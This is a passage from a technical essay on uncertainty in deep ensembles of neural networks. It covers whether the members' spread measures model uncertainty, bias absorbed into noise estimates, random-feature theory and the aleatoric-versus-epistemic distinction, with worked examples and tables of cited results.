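Now square both sides and average over the M members. The cross term is 2(μ̄ − f) times the average of μₘ − μ̄, which is zero by the definition of μ̄. Therefore

(1/M) Σ (μₘ − f)² = (μ̄ − f)² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

For any set of predictions and any number of members, the members' average squared error exactly equals the squared error of the ensemble mean plus the spread. Since a square cannot be negative, the average squared error is at least as large as the spread.

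At input A, the five predictions miss a true value of 13 by 2.8, 3.2, 2.5, 3.1 and 2.9. The average of their squared errors is 8.47, which equals the squared error of the ensemble mean of 10.1 (8.41) plus the spread (0.06). The spread is therefore a valid lower bound on the average squared error, but it is far too low for a user to recognize from it that the predictions are poor.

At input B, the spread was 6.8, so the networks' average squared error is at least 6.8 whatever the true value is, and at least one network must be off by 2.6 or more. This bound does not apply to the ensemble mean, which is exactly right if the true value at B is 10.

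In *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived this identity and called the spread the ensemble's ambiguity. They used the spread to choose training examples, because it can be calculated without knowing the true outcome and a large spread guarantees a large average error. In their experiment, five networks learned a square wave, a function that jumps between two values. Training started with one example, and Krogh and Vedelsby repeatedly added whichever of 800 random inputs had the largest spread. On average, this produced more accurate ensembles than adding examples at random, and the results varied less from run to run.

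Krogh and Vedelsby also warned that a small spread does not imply a small error. They wrote that the networks in a strongly biased ensemble implement very similar functions and therefore agree even on inputs outside the training set. This is how A could have a spread of 0.06 and a squared error above 8.

The identity also holds only for squared error and an ensemble that averages its members' predictions. Wood and colleagues note that people often wrongly cite it as the reason all ensembles work.

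### How bias enters the noise estimate

Bias does not necessarily disappear from the ensemble's total uncertainty, because the variance output can absorb it. Hold a network's mean prediction μ fixed at some input and let v be the variance it predicts there. Leaving out the constant, the expected Gaussian loss is

½ log v + E[(y − μ)²] / (2v)

The derivative with respect to v is 1/(2v) − E[(y − μ)²]/(2v²), which is zero when v = E[(y − μ)²]. As shown above, this expectation equals the noise variance plus the squared error of the mean, so the best-fitting variance is

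v = σ² + (f − μ)²

If the noise variance is 1 and the mean is wrong by 2.9, the loss is lowest at v = 1 + 2.9² = 9.41, so the network would overestimate the noise variance by a factor of more than nine. This happens because the likelihood depends only on how far outcomes fall from the prediction, and a consistent error adds to this distance just as noise does.

In *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) derived this result and compared noise estimates with known noise. In a toy problem, they trained five networks on 1,000 points from the curve x(1 + sin x), with x between 1 and 9. They trained the mean predictions first, then fitted a single variance for all inputs. They also used an existing model that estimates how far each point in a photograph of a room is from the camera, and added artificial noise to the true distances.

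| Experiment | Noise variance added | Noise estimate | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy curve | 0.5 | 2.53 | 2.03 |
| Toy curve | 1.0 | 2.60 | 1.60 |
| Toy curve | 2.0 | 4.72 | 2.72 |
| Toy curve | 8.0 | 10.54 | 2.54 |
| Distances in rooms | 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| Distances in rooms | 0.25 | 0.344 | 0.094 |
| Distances in rooms | 1.0 | 1.093 | 0.093 |

The formula predicts a constant excess as long as the error of the mean stays the same. In the room experiment the excess is almost exactly constant, as it should be when a single existing model makes all the predictions. Part of the excess could be measurement noise already in the recorded distances. The toy results follow the formula less closely because the estimates varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.21 at the lowest noise level.

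Zhang and colleagues propose a correction that estimates each example's noise and subtracts it from the outcome. Their derivation for the simple case of one variance for all inputs shows that the correction removes only the square of the average error, so an error that is positive at some inputs and negative at others still counts as noise. In the room experiment, the correction lowered the estimated noise variance from 0.344 to 0.281, when the added noise had a variance of 0.25.

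The total uncertainty may therefore be about right even though its division into noise and model uncertainty is wrong. If a network's mean is biased but its variance output fits the outcomes well, its intervals will be wide enough to allow for the bias. But the user will attribute the width to noise and conclude that improving the model would not help, when a better model would narrow the intervals.

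This also limits when the example at input A could occur. The noise estimate there was 4.0, but an error of 2.9 in the mean should raise that estimate to at least 8.41. A true value of 13 is therefore plausible only if the networks were trained on few outcomes near A, or if their variance outputs fitted those outcomes badly.

The formula also implies that if every member's variance output is at its best value, the average of these outputs is σ² plus the members' average squared error. By the lower-bound identity, this equals σ² + (μ̄ − f)² + spread. The noise estimate therefore already contains the spread, and the usual total counts it twice. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) reports a related problem in networks that predict scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate the probabilities of particle collision outcomes. The members' average learned uncertainty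 was well calibrated when noise in the data dominated, but not when the networks' own errors did. Training a variance output has other faults, some of which make the noise estimate too small.

### An experiment with a known truth

Jiménez and colleagues argue that only a simulation can show which components of epistemic uncertainty a method measures, because the researcher can draw new training sets and knows the true function. They generated outcomes from

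y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + ε

where the noise ε has variance x⁴. The inputs lie between 0 and 1 and follow a Beta(1.2, 0.5) distribution, which puts most of them near 1. On the right, the curve is almost flat, data are plentiful and the noise is strong. On the left, there is hardly any noise, but the curve oscillates rapidly and data are scarce. It completes about seven full oscillations between 0 and 0.2, while only about 7 per cent of the inputs fall there, or seven examples in a training set of 100.

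To measure the true variance of the predictions, they drew 20 training sets and trained ten networks with different seeds on each. They call the resulting predictions the reference distribution. Its variance divides into seed variance and data variance, and the distance of its mean from the true curve gives the bias. They compared this distribution with ten-member deep ensembles, each trained on a single dataset, and did so for training sets of 50, 100 and 500 examples. All the networks had four hidden layers of 100 units.

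With more training examples, the seed variance and data variance of the reference distribution fell, as did the spread of the ensembles. On the left, however, the predictions remained far from the true curve, and the noise estimate remained much too high even with 500 examples. Jiménez and colleagues suggest that the observations lay roughly symmetrically around the learned curve, so the networks treated the oscillations as noise. The formula for the best-fitting variance supports this explanation. A network that predicts a flat line through the middle of a sine wave has an average squared error of 0.5, so its noise estimate should be near that value. The true noise variance is below 0.002 everywhere to the left of 0.2.

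They also divided the inputs into four groups by the strength of the true noise and the size of the bias. The noise estimate was less accurate where the bias was large.

The averages over all test inputs are as follows.

| | 100 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the reference distribution | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Spread of the deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Square root of that spread | 0.084 | 0.063 |
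| Bias of the deep ensemble | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| Bias of the reference distribution | 0.084 | 0.044 |

The spread was about a sixth of the reference variance with 100 examples and less than a third of it with 500. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the gap to the missing data variance and report a similar pattern for taxi journeys in New York. But the missing data variance may not explain the whole gap. In their simulation, the seed variance exceeded the data variance at almost all inputs, so the seed variance alone was probably larger than the ensemble's spread. Also, every reference network trained for 500 passes through the data, while some ensembles trained for only 50 or 250.

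They also state that the bias is often larger than the epistemic estimate. Their table gives the bias in the units of y and the spread in squared units, so the bias must be compared with the square root of the spread. With 100 examples, the ensemble's bias is still larger, at 0.147 against 0.084. The bias of the reference distribution, which averages over more training sets, is no larger than the square root of the spread with 100 examples and smaller with 500. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a severe failure on the left of the curve than of a bias that generally exceeds the spread.

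### Whether flexible networks have much bias

One reply is that bias matters little for modern networks. Huang and colleagues say that model uncertainty, by which they mean approximation error, is usually negligible in overparameterized networks, because a sufficiently wide network can approximate any continuous function. Jiménez and colleagues accept this but argue that some estimation bias is unavoidable with a finite training set, since a method that favoured no functions over others could not generalise from its examples.

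Their experiment supports the answer. A network with one input, four hidden layers of 100 units and two outputs has about 30,700 weights, some 300 times the number of examples in the medium-sized training set. It can represent a far closer fit to the oscillations than the one it learned. The theorem that wide networks can approximate any continuous function guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and training on seven points cannot reliably find them.

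A more flexible network may still reduce the bias in practice. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* reports that, for collisions that turn two gluons into two photons and a gluon, averaging over an ensemble could not remove the bias, and only a more expressive network reduced it significantly. How much bias remains depends on the function, the data and the network, so a user cannot assume that it is negligible just because the network is large.

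*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) offers a different reply, from classification, where models predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It groups the inputs that receive the same set of predictions from the ensemble's members, and compares those predictions with the actual frequency of "yes" in the group. Hoarau calls the ensemble epistemically calibrated if the spread equals the members' average squared distance from that frequency. By the lower-bound identity, this happens exactly when the average prediction equals the frequency.

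The frequency is an average over a group of inputs, so an ensemble can pass this test even if it is too high at some inputs and too low at others. Hoarau therefore presents the result as complementary to the argument of Jiménez and colleagues, since bias may rule out a complete estimate of epistemic uncertainty, but a user can trust the spread locally where it passes the test. On image data, methods with similar predictive performance differed substantially in how well they did on the test. The test also needs a lot of data, because the number of possible combinations of predictions grows exponentially with the number of ensemble members.

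### Treating the spread as a lower bound

For safety-critical uses, Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as "lower bounds on reducible uncertainty". They also advise checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, and using several methods that measure different components.

The lower bound applies to the expected squared error of a single network, but users of an ensemble normally rely on its mean. Huang and colleagues showed that averaging M members divides the seed variance by M and leaves the data variance unchanged. Averaging does not change the bias either. In the example with three training sets, the expected squared error of a five-member ensemble's mean is 7.84 + 0.38 + 0.06/5, or about 8.23. The spread thus measures the component that averaging largely removes, and the error of the ensemble mean can be smaller than the spread, as at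 input B. Only the advice's warning about small spreads still holds, because a small spread is not evidence that the bias or the data variance is small.

A single held-out outcome differs from the prediction because of both noise and model error, which makes it difficult to check for bias. If the errors at neighbouring inputs mostly have the same sign, the model is probably biased there. On the left of the simulated curve, however, the error changes sign with every oscillation, so a few scattered outcomes would look like noise around a flat line. Repeated measurements at exactly the same input would separate noise from model error, because the true value is fixed and only the noise makes the outcomes differ.

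## The view that the spread reflects the training procedure

Jiménez and colleagues accept that the spread measures part of what a model does not know. A stronger criticism is that the spread instead measures how much the prediction would change if the user changed the model or the way of training it. On this view, the spread of 6.8 at input B describes these particular networks, and a different design trained on the same examples could give 0.7 or 70.

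In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025) support this view mathematically for overparameterized models, which can fit every training point exactly.

### Random-feature regression

Exact formulas for ordinary networks are out of reach, so Dern and colleagues study a simpler model with one hidden layer. The hidden layer's weights are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights. The prediction is

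h(x) = (1/√D) Σ θᵢ φ(ωᵢ, x)

where the sum runs over D hidden units. Here ωᵢ stands for the random weights of unit i, φ(ωᵢ, x) is the unit's output, called a random feature, and θᵢ is its trained output weight. In the common ReLU design, the feature equals ωᵢ·x when that is positive and zero otherwise.

With more features than training examples, many sets of output weights fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent that starts with all output weights at zero reaches the set whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. The seed therefore affects the prediction only through the random features.

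As D grows, the differences between one draw of features and another average out. Let k(x, x′) be the product of a feature's values at x and x′, averaged over all possible draws. In the limit of infinitely many features, the prediction is

h∞(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

where y lists the training outcomes, K contains the values of k for every pair of training inputs, and k(x) contains its values between x and each training input. This prediction is the same for every seed.

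### The spread as the effect of a larger model

The paper's central theorem is that an infinite ensemble of these models, each with the same finite number of features, predicts exactly h∞(x). In the proof, a feature's value at x is the sum of a linear function of its values at the training inputs and a remainder uncorrelated with them. Every member fits the training outcomes exactly, so the linear part contributes h∞(x) to every member's prediction, and members differ only because of the remainder. If the remainder's contribution averages to zero over seeds, the average prediction is h∞(x).

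The spread over all seeds is the average squared distance from the average prediction, so it becomes

spread = E[(h(x) − h∞(x))²]

This is the expected squared change in the prediction if the user replaced one member with an infinitely wide model. The formula does not include the true function f or account for the possibility of a different training set, so the spread does not measure any error the infinitely wide model makes at x.

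The theorem is too strong as an exact statement, because the remainder's contribution does not always average to zero. Suppose there is one training example, with outcome 1, and each model has two features. Each feature has the value 1 or 2 at the training input, with equal probability. Its value at x is 2 if its value at the training input is 1, and −1 if that value is 2. The product of the two values is therefore 2 or −2, which averages to zero, so the infinitely wide model predicts 0 at x. A model with two features predicts 2 if both have the value 1 at the training input, −0.5 if both have the value 2, and 0 otherwise. Its average prediction over seeds is 0.375.

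The gap shrinks quickly as features are added. With 200 features it is about 0.002, while the standard deviation of the predictions over seeds is about 0.06. The interpretation is therefore a good approximation for models with many features. In a test with ReLU features, Dern and colleagues saw no difference between the average of 10,000 models and the infinitely wide model. They found a clear difference when many training points lay very close together, which they attribute to numerical instability.

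### When the spread is proportional to a posterior variance

If the features' values follow a Gaussian distribution, the spread over seeds for N training examples has a simple formula:

spread = V(x) · yᵀK⁻¹y / (D − N − 1)

V(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x)

V(x) is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with prior covariance k. A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model whose prior treats the function's values at any set of inputs as jointly Gaussian. The factor that multiplies V(x) is the same for every x, so the spread and the posterior variance rank inputs in the same order. Dern and colleagues accept that Gaussian features would justify using the spread as a measure of uncertainty.

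Even then, the size of the spread depends on the model. With 6 training examples and 200 features, the denominator is 193. With 2,000 features it is 1,993, so the spread is about a tenth as large, although V(x) is the same. A Bayesian who fits the scale of the prior to the data by maximum likelihood gets a posterior variance of V(x) · yᵀK⁻¹y / N. With 200 features, the spread is 6/193 of that, about 3 per cent.

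Other features can also make the ranking wrong. Dern and colleagues give an example that, after rescaling, has one training point and one feature. The feature's value at the training input is 3, −3, 4 or −4 with equal probability. At a new input P, the feature is 5 if its size at the training input was 3, and zero otherwise. At another input Q, it is 5 if that size was 4, and zero otherwise. The posterior variance is the same at P and Q because the feature's average squared value is 12.5 at both, and neither value is correlated with the value at the training input.

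The model fits the outcome y by setting its weight to y divided by the feature's value at the training input. At P it predicts 0 half the time and otherwise 5y/3 or −5y/3, so the spread is 1.39y². At Q the nonzero predictions are 5y/4 and −5y/4, so the spread is 0.78y². The spread is 1.8 times as large at P as at Q, although the two inputs are equally uncertain under the Bayesian calculation.

ReLU features have the same kind of dependence. A ReLU feature of a single input variable has only two random numbers, a slope and an offset, so its values at several training inputs largely determine its value elsewhere. Dern and colleagues trained models with 200 ReLU features on six points from a sine wave and estimated the spread from 20,000 models. The shape of the spread across the input range differed substantially from that of V(x). They saw similar differences with another type of feature and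 with two-dimensional inputs.

A wrong shape is more serious than a wrong scale. Multiplying every spread by the same number can correct the scale, but an active-learning algorithm that relies on a wrong shape will choose different examples than a Bayesian would. However, these tests were very small, and Dern and colleagues agree that Gaussian features are reasonable to assume in the limit of high-dimensional data. The Bayesian interpretation may therefore hold better for inputs with many dimensions than for inputs with one or two.

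### Larger models and ensembles of image classifiers

The theory followed an experiment in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022), which compared an ensemble of four image classifiers with a single, wider network. Both had a Brier score (the squared error of the predicted class probabilities) of 0.084. The paper also measured how much each improved on one of the ensemble's smaller networks for each image. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81, and of 0.76 on a second, harder set of images.

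On average, an ensemble improves on its members by an amount equal to the spread of their predicted probabilities. This follows from the same identity that makes the spread a lower bound on the members' average error. Abe and colleagues therefore concluded that the spread estimates how much improvement to expect from a larger model.

Some correlation is expected because both improvements are measured against the same small network, and almost any better model will improve on it where it does badly. Comparisons between two equally good ensembles gave similar correlations, so the wide network resembled the ensemble about as closely as another ensemble would. These results are still compatible with the standard interpretation, since a larger model might help most on images for which the training data are sparse.

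A second study, by Abe and colleagues, tests that interpretation more directly. It examined 13 ensembles of five networks each on familiar images and on images from other sources or with artificial distortions. The networks in an ensemble disagreed more on the unfamiliar images, but the individual networks were also less certain about them. Among images with the same average uncertainty across the individual networks, disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and unfamiliar ones. Exact Bayesian inference, by contrast, gave a higher variance on unfamiliar inputs even after a comparable adjustment.

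Abe and colleagues therefore advise caution in using ensembles to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Their result is for classifiers, whose uncertainty comes from the same class probabilities as their predictions. A regression network has a separate output for the variance, so it does not follow that the spread in regression also adds no information about unfamiliarity beyond the noise estimate.

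### Training with one best solution

The spread can be zero despite model uncertainty when training has only one possible result. Suppose that every member fits a straight line to the same 20 noisy points by least squares. Training reaches the same best line from any starting weights, so the spread is zero at every input. The slope is still uncertain, because another 20 points would give a different line.

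Young proves a general version of this result. If the best predictor is unique and the model can represent it, and if training converges to it for every seed, then the members' disagreement falls to zero no matter how much remains unknown.

Young's example has binary labels and two regions. In the first region, labels are fair coin flips. In the second, a hidden bit determines whether the label is 1 with probability 0.9 or 0.1. The task is to predict a label in the second region, but all the available data come from the first, so they contain no information about the hidden bit. The members train on many such problems, each with its own hidden bit, and learn what to predict from the data available in each. Their best forecast is a probability of 0.5.

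For labels, Young measures uncertainty by entropy, in nats. A forecast of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.693. Someone who knew the hidden bit would forecast 0.9 or 0.1, either of which has an entropy of 0.325. The difference, 0.368, is the epistemic uncertainty. The corresponding measure for an ensemble is the entropy of its average forecast minus the average entropy of its members' forecasts. If half the members predicted 0.9 and half 0.1, this would also be 0.368. But training rewards every member for predicting 0.5, and if they all do, the measure is zero.

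Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem and repeated the experiment ten times. Early in training, the average disagreement was 0.231 nats, which reflected the random starting weights. After 3,000 times as much training, it had fallen to 0.00035 nats. The true value was 0.368 nats throughout.

This result applies most directly to models trained on a family of problems, as some recent predictors are. An ordinary deep ensemble is trained on one dataset, which is usually consistent with many solutions, and Young treats that case separately.

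### Training with many solutions

When many solutions fit the data, the spread depends on where training started. In the noise-free linear model described earlier, the spread is α²‖Px‖² and the posterior variance is τ²‖Px‖². Their ratio, (α/τ)², is the variance of the starting weights divided by that of the prior, and it can be arbitrarily large or small.

In the earlier example with two weights, the spread at (1, 1) is α². It is 0.01 if α is 0.1 and 9 if α is 3, although the training example is the same and every member fits it perfectly. In the earlier simulation, Young varied α by a factor of about 300, which changes the spread by a factor of about 100,000. The spread equalled the posterior variance only when α equalled τ.

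For the linear model, Young goes too far in concluding that the epistemic uncertainty appears in neither the formula for many solutions nor the one for a single solution. Both the spread and the posterior variance contain the factor ‖Px‖², which measures how much of x the data leave undetermined and depends on which inputs are in the training set. A badly chosen α scales the spread equally at every input, so the spread still ranks inputs correctly, and adding an example in a new direction still reduces it. The result is a strong objection to reading the size of the spread as an amount of uncertainty, but not to using the spread to compare inputs within one ensemble.

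### Ensembles of ensembles

A user can also shrink the spread by making each member of the ensemble an ensemble itself, a setup Kirsch (2025) considers in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*. Averaging k independently trained networks divides the seed variance by k, so the members disagree less as k grows.

At input B, the variance over all seeds estimated from the five networks is 8.5. If each member were the average of ten networks, the expected variance between members would be 0.85, and if each were the average of a hundred, it would be 0.085. The training data would be the same in every case.

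Regrouping existing networks has a similar effect. At input B, the first four networks predict 7, 12, 9 and 14, each with a noise variance of 1. Treating the first two as one member and the last two as another gives two members with means of 9.5 and 11.5. Each member's predicted variance is 7.25, because it includes the disagreement between its two networks.

| | Noise estimate | Spread | Total variance |
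|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate networks | 1 | 7.25 | 8.25 |
| Two pairs | 7.25 | 1 | 8.25 |

The forecast and its total variance are unchanged, but the share of that variance attributed to model uncertainty falls from 88 per cent to 12 per cent, with the rest counted as noise. The split therefore depends on what the user counts as a member of the ensemble.

Kirsch demonstrated the collapse with networks trained on four noisy points from a sine curve. Ten sub-ensembles disagreed less as each grew from 1 to 64 networks, even far from the training points. Regrouping 24 image classifiers also reduced the measured disagreement on unfamiliar images and made it slightly less effective for distinguishing them from familiar ones.

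A defender can reply that the smaller spread is correct in one respect, because the combined members are more accurate than single networks. But averaging does not change the bias or the data variance, so someone who reads the spread as the whole epistemic uncertainty would wrongly conclude that a hundred times as much computing had removed 99 per cent of that uncertainty.

### How far the theory applies to trained networks

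The theoretical results apply to models with fixed features or linear predictions, but ordinary networks learn their features during training. Kirsch suggests that a wide network may behave like an ensemble internally, because its layers average over many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and its spread would shrink as the networks became wider.

To test this, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks to recognise handwritten digits and measured how much the networks disagreed on digits and on pictures of clothing, which were not in the training data.

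| Width relative to the smallest network | Disagreement on digits (nats) | Disagreement on clothing (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.228 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 0.162 |
| 32 | 0.011 | 0.110 |
| 128 | 0.010 | 0.110 |

Accuracy on the digits stayed between 98 and 98.7 per cent. The disagreement fell by half or more, so its size clearly depended on the design of the network. Yet it distinguished clothing from digits slightly better, as the probability that a random picture of clothing produced more disagreement than a random digit rose from 82 to 85 per cent. The scale changed much more than the ranking, as in the linear model. Kirsch notes that the results are consistent with internal averaging but do not prove it is the cause.

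The disagreement also stopped falling at the largest widths. Infinitely wide networks can still disagree, contrary to Kirsch's suggestion that they would all make identical predictions. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier theorem by Lee and colleagues that infinitely wide networks with ordinary random starting weights have a nonzero spread away from the training data. Each network starts as a different random function, and training removes the differences only where the data constrain the function. The random-feature models of Dern and colleagues lose their spread at infinite width because their output weights start at zero, so they all start as the same function.

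Dern and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on 12,000 examples of California house prices. Once the members had enough weights to fit the data, a large ensemble's predictions came closer to those of a single large network, as the theory predicts, though the change was less sharp than with random features. The theory also predicts that an ensemble and a single network with the same total number of weights should vary about equally from one training run to another, but the ensembles varied less. Dern and colleagues suspect that large networks are less stable to train, but did not investigate further.

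Some networks used in practice disagree very little. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studies networks for data about connected items, such as road sensors. In regression, the spread was tiny compared with the noise estimate. On a traffic dataset, a Gaussian process with much more epistemic uncertainty gave the outcomes a higher likelihood, which suggests that the ensemble's spread was too small. Without this comparison, the small spread could also have meant that the data were noisy and the networks had learned the relation well. The paper attributes the agreement to networks converging to very similar functions and finds that smoothing, which averages information between connected items, limits their disagreement.

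Fort and colleagues found the opposite with image classifiers, where networks trained from different seeds learned clearly different functions. Whether ensemble members converge thus depends on the type of network and the task, which is a reason not to compare the size of the spread between different kinds of model.

### Whether a suitable prior restores the Bayesian meaning

One reply to these criticisms is that ensembles are Bayesian, with an implicit prior. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) shows that a deep ensemble performs exact Bayesian averaging if the prior is chosen to maximise the probability of the observed data. Such a prior puts all its probability on weights that fit the data as well as possible. These weights all have the same likelihood, so the posterior equals the prior. An ensemble of M equally good networks corresponds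 to a prior with probability 1/M on each.

This justifies averaging the members but gives little support to the size of their spread. In the two-weight example, setting w₁ = 2 fits the training example perfectly whatever the value of w₂, so any distribution over w₂ satisfies the conditions of Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues. One such distribution spreads w₂ widely, and another sets it to zero with certainty, which makes the spread zero everywhere. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either, so the training procedure still determines the size of the spread.

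Another reply is to choose the prior first and then change the training to match it. Osband and colleagues did this by perturbing the outcomes and giving each member its own draw from the prior, and Young agrees that such changes restore the Bayesian meaning in the linear model. Zanger and colleagues extend the idea to random network distillation, which trains one network to match another with fixed random weights and uses the squared error as the measure of uncertainty. They prove that, for infinitely wide networks, this error matches the spread of an ordinary deep ensemble, apart from a factor of two. If the fixed network is specially constructed, the errors instead have the same distribution as draws from an exact Bayesian posterior minus the posterior mean.

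Because the imitating network never receives the real outcomes, its match with an ordinary ensemble implies that in this limit the spread depends only on the design of the network and on where the training inputs lie. The spread is zero at the training inputs and generally positive elsewhere, which supports the claim that it contains information about the data. But it would not increase if the outcomes varied more sharply than the networks could follow from so few examples.

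Dependence on a chosen scale is not in itself a defect. A Bayesian's posterior variance at (1, 1) depends on τ just as the spread depends on α, because the data contain no information about w₂. But a Bayesian chooses τ to express a belief about the function, whereas engineers usually choose α to make training work well.

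## The view that the two kinds of uncertainty cannot be cleanly divided

Critics of the distinction doubt that there is a definite amount of epistemic uncertainty for the spread to capture. They argue that the same uncertainty can be aleatoric or epistemic depending on the model, the recorded inputs and the data that the user could still collect. The views described so far all rely on there being a definite amount, though they differ on how much of it the spread captures.

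### A choice that the modeller makes

The argument comes from engineering, where separating the two kinds of uncertainty can take a lot of work. According to the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, one set of guidelines for assessing earthquake hazards required this separation, and much of the effort in any assessment that followed the guidelines would go into handling uncertainty.

In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) defined an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and as aleatory (their word for aleatoric) if the modeller foresees no such possibility. Two engineers with different budgets could therefore correctly classify the same uncertainty differently.

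Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still considered the classification useful within a given model because it shows which uncertainties might be reducible. They gave more weight to the fact that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on each other. Suppose that two beams come from one batch of steel, which is equally likely to be sound or weak. Sound beams never fail and weak beams fail with probability 0.2, so each beam fails with probability 0.1. An engineer who treats the failures as independent would calculate a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 that both beams fail. But the beams are either both sound or both weak, so the correct probability is ½ × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02.

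If a regression model forecasts 100 outcomes that each have independent noise with a variance of 4, the average of those outcomes has a variance of only 0.04. If the variance of 4 comes instead from a single unknown error that shifts all 100 forecasts equally, the average still has a variance of 4. A user who adds up or averages forecasts therefore needs some version of the distinction between noise and model uncertainty, even if where to draw the line is a matter of choice.

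### A coin flip that nobody recorded

Suppose that the outcome is

y = x + z

where z is +1 or −1, and a new flip of a fair coin decides which for every example. The data contain x and y but not z. The best prediction is x, and the outcome always misses it by exactly 1, so the noise variance is 1. Five networks with plenty of training data would all learn this. Their noise estimate would be 1 and their spread close to zero, and a user would conclude that the uncertainty is aleatoric.

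Now suppose that someone starts to record the coin. Given both x and z, the outcome is certain and the noise variance is 0, even though only the list of inputs has changed. New networks that receive z are uncertain about its effect until they learn it, and that uncertainty is epistemic. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) quotes Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who wrote that "the character of the aleatory uncertainty 'transforms' into epistemic uncertainty".

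*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, by Gruber and colleagues, gives the general formula for an unrecorded input Z. It is another use of the law of total variance:

Var(Y | x) = E[Var(Y | x, Z)] + E[(E[Y | x, Z] − E[Y | x])²]

The noise variance without Z equals the average noise variance with Z, plus the average squared shift in the mean that Z causes. In the coin example, these terms are 0 and 1.

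The formula gives an average over the values of Z, so recording Z can also show that some outcomes are noisier than they seemed. Suppose that two instruments each took half of the measurements, that their errors are Gaussian with variances of 1 and 9, and that Z records which instrument was used. Without Z, the noise variance is 5, and a Gaussian 95 per cent interval extends about 4.4 either side of the prediction. This interval contains almost every measurement from the better instrument but only about 86 per cent of those from the worse one. Gruber and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the unrecorded input has no effect on the mean.

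Aleatoric uncertainty can be defined as Var(Y | x), and epistemic uncertainty as everything else. This definition is precise, but the division then depends on which inputs x includes. Uncertainty about the roll of a die is purely aleatoric for someone with no measurements, but would not be aleatoric at all for someone who had measured the die's starting position and every movement. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a similar example, in which two classes overlap when a classifier has one input but separate completely when it has two.

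### Data that never help

The unrecorded coin shows that new inputs can change the classification. Young shows that the classification is ambiguous even when the model and inputs stay the same.

In the coin example, every outcome had its own flip. If a single flip fixed z for all the examples, the first example would reveal it, and everyone would call the uncertainty epistemic. Young's two-region problem, described earlier, also has a single flip, which sets the hidden bit, but the training data do not depend on that bit. They all come from one region, here called region 0, where every outcome is a fresh coin flip. The task is to predict an outcome in region 1, where, in the simplest version, the outcome always equals the hidden bit.

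With no data, the best forecast is even odds, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. Any set of examples from region 0 is equally probable under both values of the hidden bit, so a million of them would leave the forecast unchanged. Someone who knew the bit would predict the outcome with certainty, so none of the uncertainty is aleatoric. A single example from region 1 reveals the bit and removes all the uncertainty. This is Young's first theorem.

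The second theorem covers the earlier, noisy version, in which outcomes in region 1 match the hidden bit only 90% of the time. Examples from region 0 leave region 1's epistemic uncertainty at 0.368 nats. One example from region 1 reduces it to 0.146 nats, and a second reduces it to 0.083 nats on average. Young proves that after k examples from region 1 it is at most 0.6ᵏ nats, which is about 0.006 nats when k is 10.

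This contrast also holds when region 1 is rare in the training data rather than absent. Suppose one training example in 10,000 comes from region 1. More of the same data would eventually remove the uncertainty, but by Young's formula at least a quarter of it, 0.092 nats, remains on average after 7,800 examples. A user who can collect that many examples would do much better to take ten examples from region 1 instead.

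Young's third theorem concerns two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty. The first is uncertainty caused by not knowing some quantity. Mutual information, the usual measure in classification, follows this definition. The second, used by Kendall and Gal, is uncertainty that more training data would remove.

The noise-free construction shows that no division of uncertainty into two kinds can satisfy both definitions. All 0.693 nats of uncertainty come from the hidden bit, so they are epistemic by the first definition. More training data would not reduce this uncertainty, so under the second definition it must be aleatoric if there are only two kinds, even though nothing about the outcome is random once the bit is known.

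### Three classes instead of two

Young therefore proposes three classes: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and epistemic uncertainty that only different data would remove.

The linear model with two weights shows all three in a regression problem. The prediction is x·w, each weight has a prior variance of 1, and the outcome noise has a variance of 1. All training inputs are at (1, 0), so they give information about w₁ but not w₂. After n examples, the posterior variance of w₁ is 1/(n + 1). The variance of a new outcome at (1, 1) divides as follows.

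| Examples at (1, 0) | Aleatoric | Removable by more of the same data | Removable only by different data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 2.01 |

More examples at (1, 0) soon become useless, while a single example at (0, 1) would halve the variance of w₂. The members of an ordinary ensemble would all fit the same w₁ and differ only in w₂, so their spread at (1, 1) would be the same in every row. Young points out that a single epistemic number does not show whether to collect more data or different data.

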